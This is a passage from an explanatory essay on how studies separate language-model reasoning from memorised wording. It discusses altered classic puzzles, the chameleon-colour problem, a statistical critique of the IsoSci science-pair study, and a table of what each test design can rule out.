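The comparison with people is less informative. The researchers excluded the few answers from people who already knew the riddle, so the experiment doesn't show how people would do if they had memorised the originals as the models had. None of the models used extended reasoning, and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. Ending a plain statement with "How is this possible?" also invites the reader to look for a trick, though most people weren't misled by it.

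*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants with different answers. The models were nearly perfect on the originals but often gave the stock solution to the variants. Prompts that encouraged structured thinking reliably improved the results, but the models still did worse on the variants than on the originals.

A model's failure on an altered puzzle doesn't by itself show that the old wording caused it, because the model might be unable to solve the new problem however it is worded. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining the two kinds of test. One of its puzzles begins with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to decide whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, because each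 meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the other by two, so the difference between any two counts changes by zero or three. For all the chameleons to be maroon, the purple and yellow counts must both reach zero, but their difference starts at two and so can never become zero. The same argument rules out the other colours.

The researchers then changed 13 to 15, so the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off and all turn maroon. A third version replaces the chameleons with 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. When fans of two different teams meet, they switch to the third team. The solution is the same as in the easy chameleon version.

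The models did well on the original puzzles and poorly on the easy versions that resembled them. Every model did better when the easy problem appeared in a new story, so the familiar wording, rather than an inability to do the reasoning, often caused their failures. This is the opposite of the usual gap, in which renaming lowers performance. The new story isn't a pure renaming because it also used larger numbers, but those shouldn't make the problem easier.

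### Science problems with the same structure

A third kind of test keeps the method roughly the same and changes the knowledge it requires. *IsoSci* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) collects 144 such pairs of science problems. In one pair, the first problem is to find the pressure of a gas and the second is to find the pH of a weak acid. In both, the solver recalls a formula, substitutes the given values and calculates the result. The pairs aren't strictly isomorphic, since the acid problem, for example, also needs a square root and a logarithm.

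Abdaljalil and colleagues tested whether reasoning modes improve reasoning or just help models recall facts. They made five comparisons, each between a model with a reasoning mode or reasoning training and one without. They counted a gain when only the reasoning version solved a problem. They argue that if better reasoning caused the gains, both problems in a pair should benefit. But in 63 of the 69 cases where a pair showed any gain, only one problem benefited. They conclude that the gains in those 63 cases (91.3%) depended on knowledge, and that reasoning modes work mainly as extended knowledge retrieval on short problems like these.

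The counts don't support this conclusion. If the ordinary version has already solved one problem in a pair, the reasoning version can gain only on the other, whatever the cause. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 62.2% of the problems with reasoning turned off, so turning it on could not produce gains on most of them. The researchers call their percentage an upper bound, because better reasoning might help only with the harder problem in a pair.

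Many of the gains may also be noise. Turning on reasoning produced 21 gains and 20 losses in Qwen3-32B, and 8 gains and 9 losses in Gemini 2.0 Flash, so there is little overall benefit to explain.

A simple calculation shows how uninformative the 91.3% is. Suppose the two problems in each pair had nothing in common. If a comparison produced *s* gains among the 144 first problems and *t* among their partners, chance alone would put both gains in the same pair about

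*s* × *t* / 144

times. For Qwen3-32B, *s* is 14 and *t* is 7, which gives 0.7. Across all five comparisons the total is about 1.9, and about 97% of pairs with a gain would have it on one side only. The observed share was lower than that, and six pairs gained on both sides. If anything, gains occurred together more often than chance predicts, which hints at some shared benefit. Four of the six came from a single comparison between two different models, so the hint is weak.

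Some of the pairs also have faults. In one published example, both problems use the central limit theorem, which gives the approximate distribution of an average, so they don't require different knowledge. The listed answer to both is 0.6247, but the answer to the second should be about 0.878, so a model that solved it correctly would have been marked wrong.

A better version of the experiment would count only pairs in which the ordinary model failed both problems, repeat each attempt several times, and supply the formulas in the prompt. If reasoning still helped when the model didn't have to recall any formulas, better retrieval couldn't be the whole explanation.

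### What each design can exclude

The table assumes that the tests are large enough and contain no accidental changes.

| Test and result | Explanations it excludes | Explanations it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A published renaming: pass | The model needs the original words | It memorised the published disguise, or recognised the puzzle |
| New random strings: pass | It needs the original words or a published disguise | It recognised a known structure, or has practised decoding strings |
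| New random strings: failure | Its performance is independent of names | Memorised wording, lost information, harder reading or too few tokens |
| New random strings and a costumed version: pass only in the costume | It needs the original words | It needs meaningful names, or reuses steps from similar stories |
| Translation into ordinary words: recovery | It can't solve the problem in any words | Lost information, harder reading or memorised wording |
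| Questions about single rules: correct answers, but failed plans | It can't read the individual rules | Errors in combining rules, or reliance on a memorised method |
| Familiar words with a changed rule: pass | It always recites the usual answer | It still needs familiar words |
| Familiar words with a changed rule: failure | It reliably follows the stated rules | Recall of the old answer, a harder problem or ambiguous wording |
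| The same altered problem in a new story: improvement | It can't solve the altered problem | Which part of the familiar wording misled it |
| New random strings with a changed rule: pass | It recites the usual method for a puzzle it recognises | It may fail on larger problems or entirely new structures |
| A new domain in ordinary words and random strings: pass on both | It needs familiar names or a known puzzle | It may fail on larger problems, and its written reasoning may not explain its answers |
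| Similar methods with different knowledge: gain on one problem only | Reasoning mode gained on both problems | Missing knowledge, chance, or a partner that was already solved |
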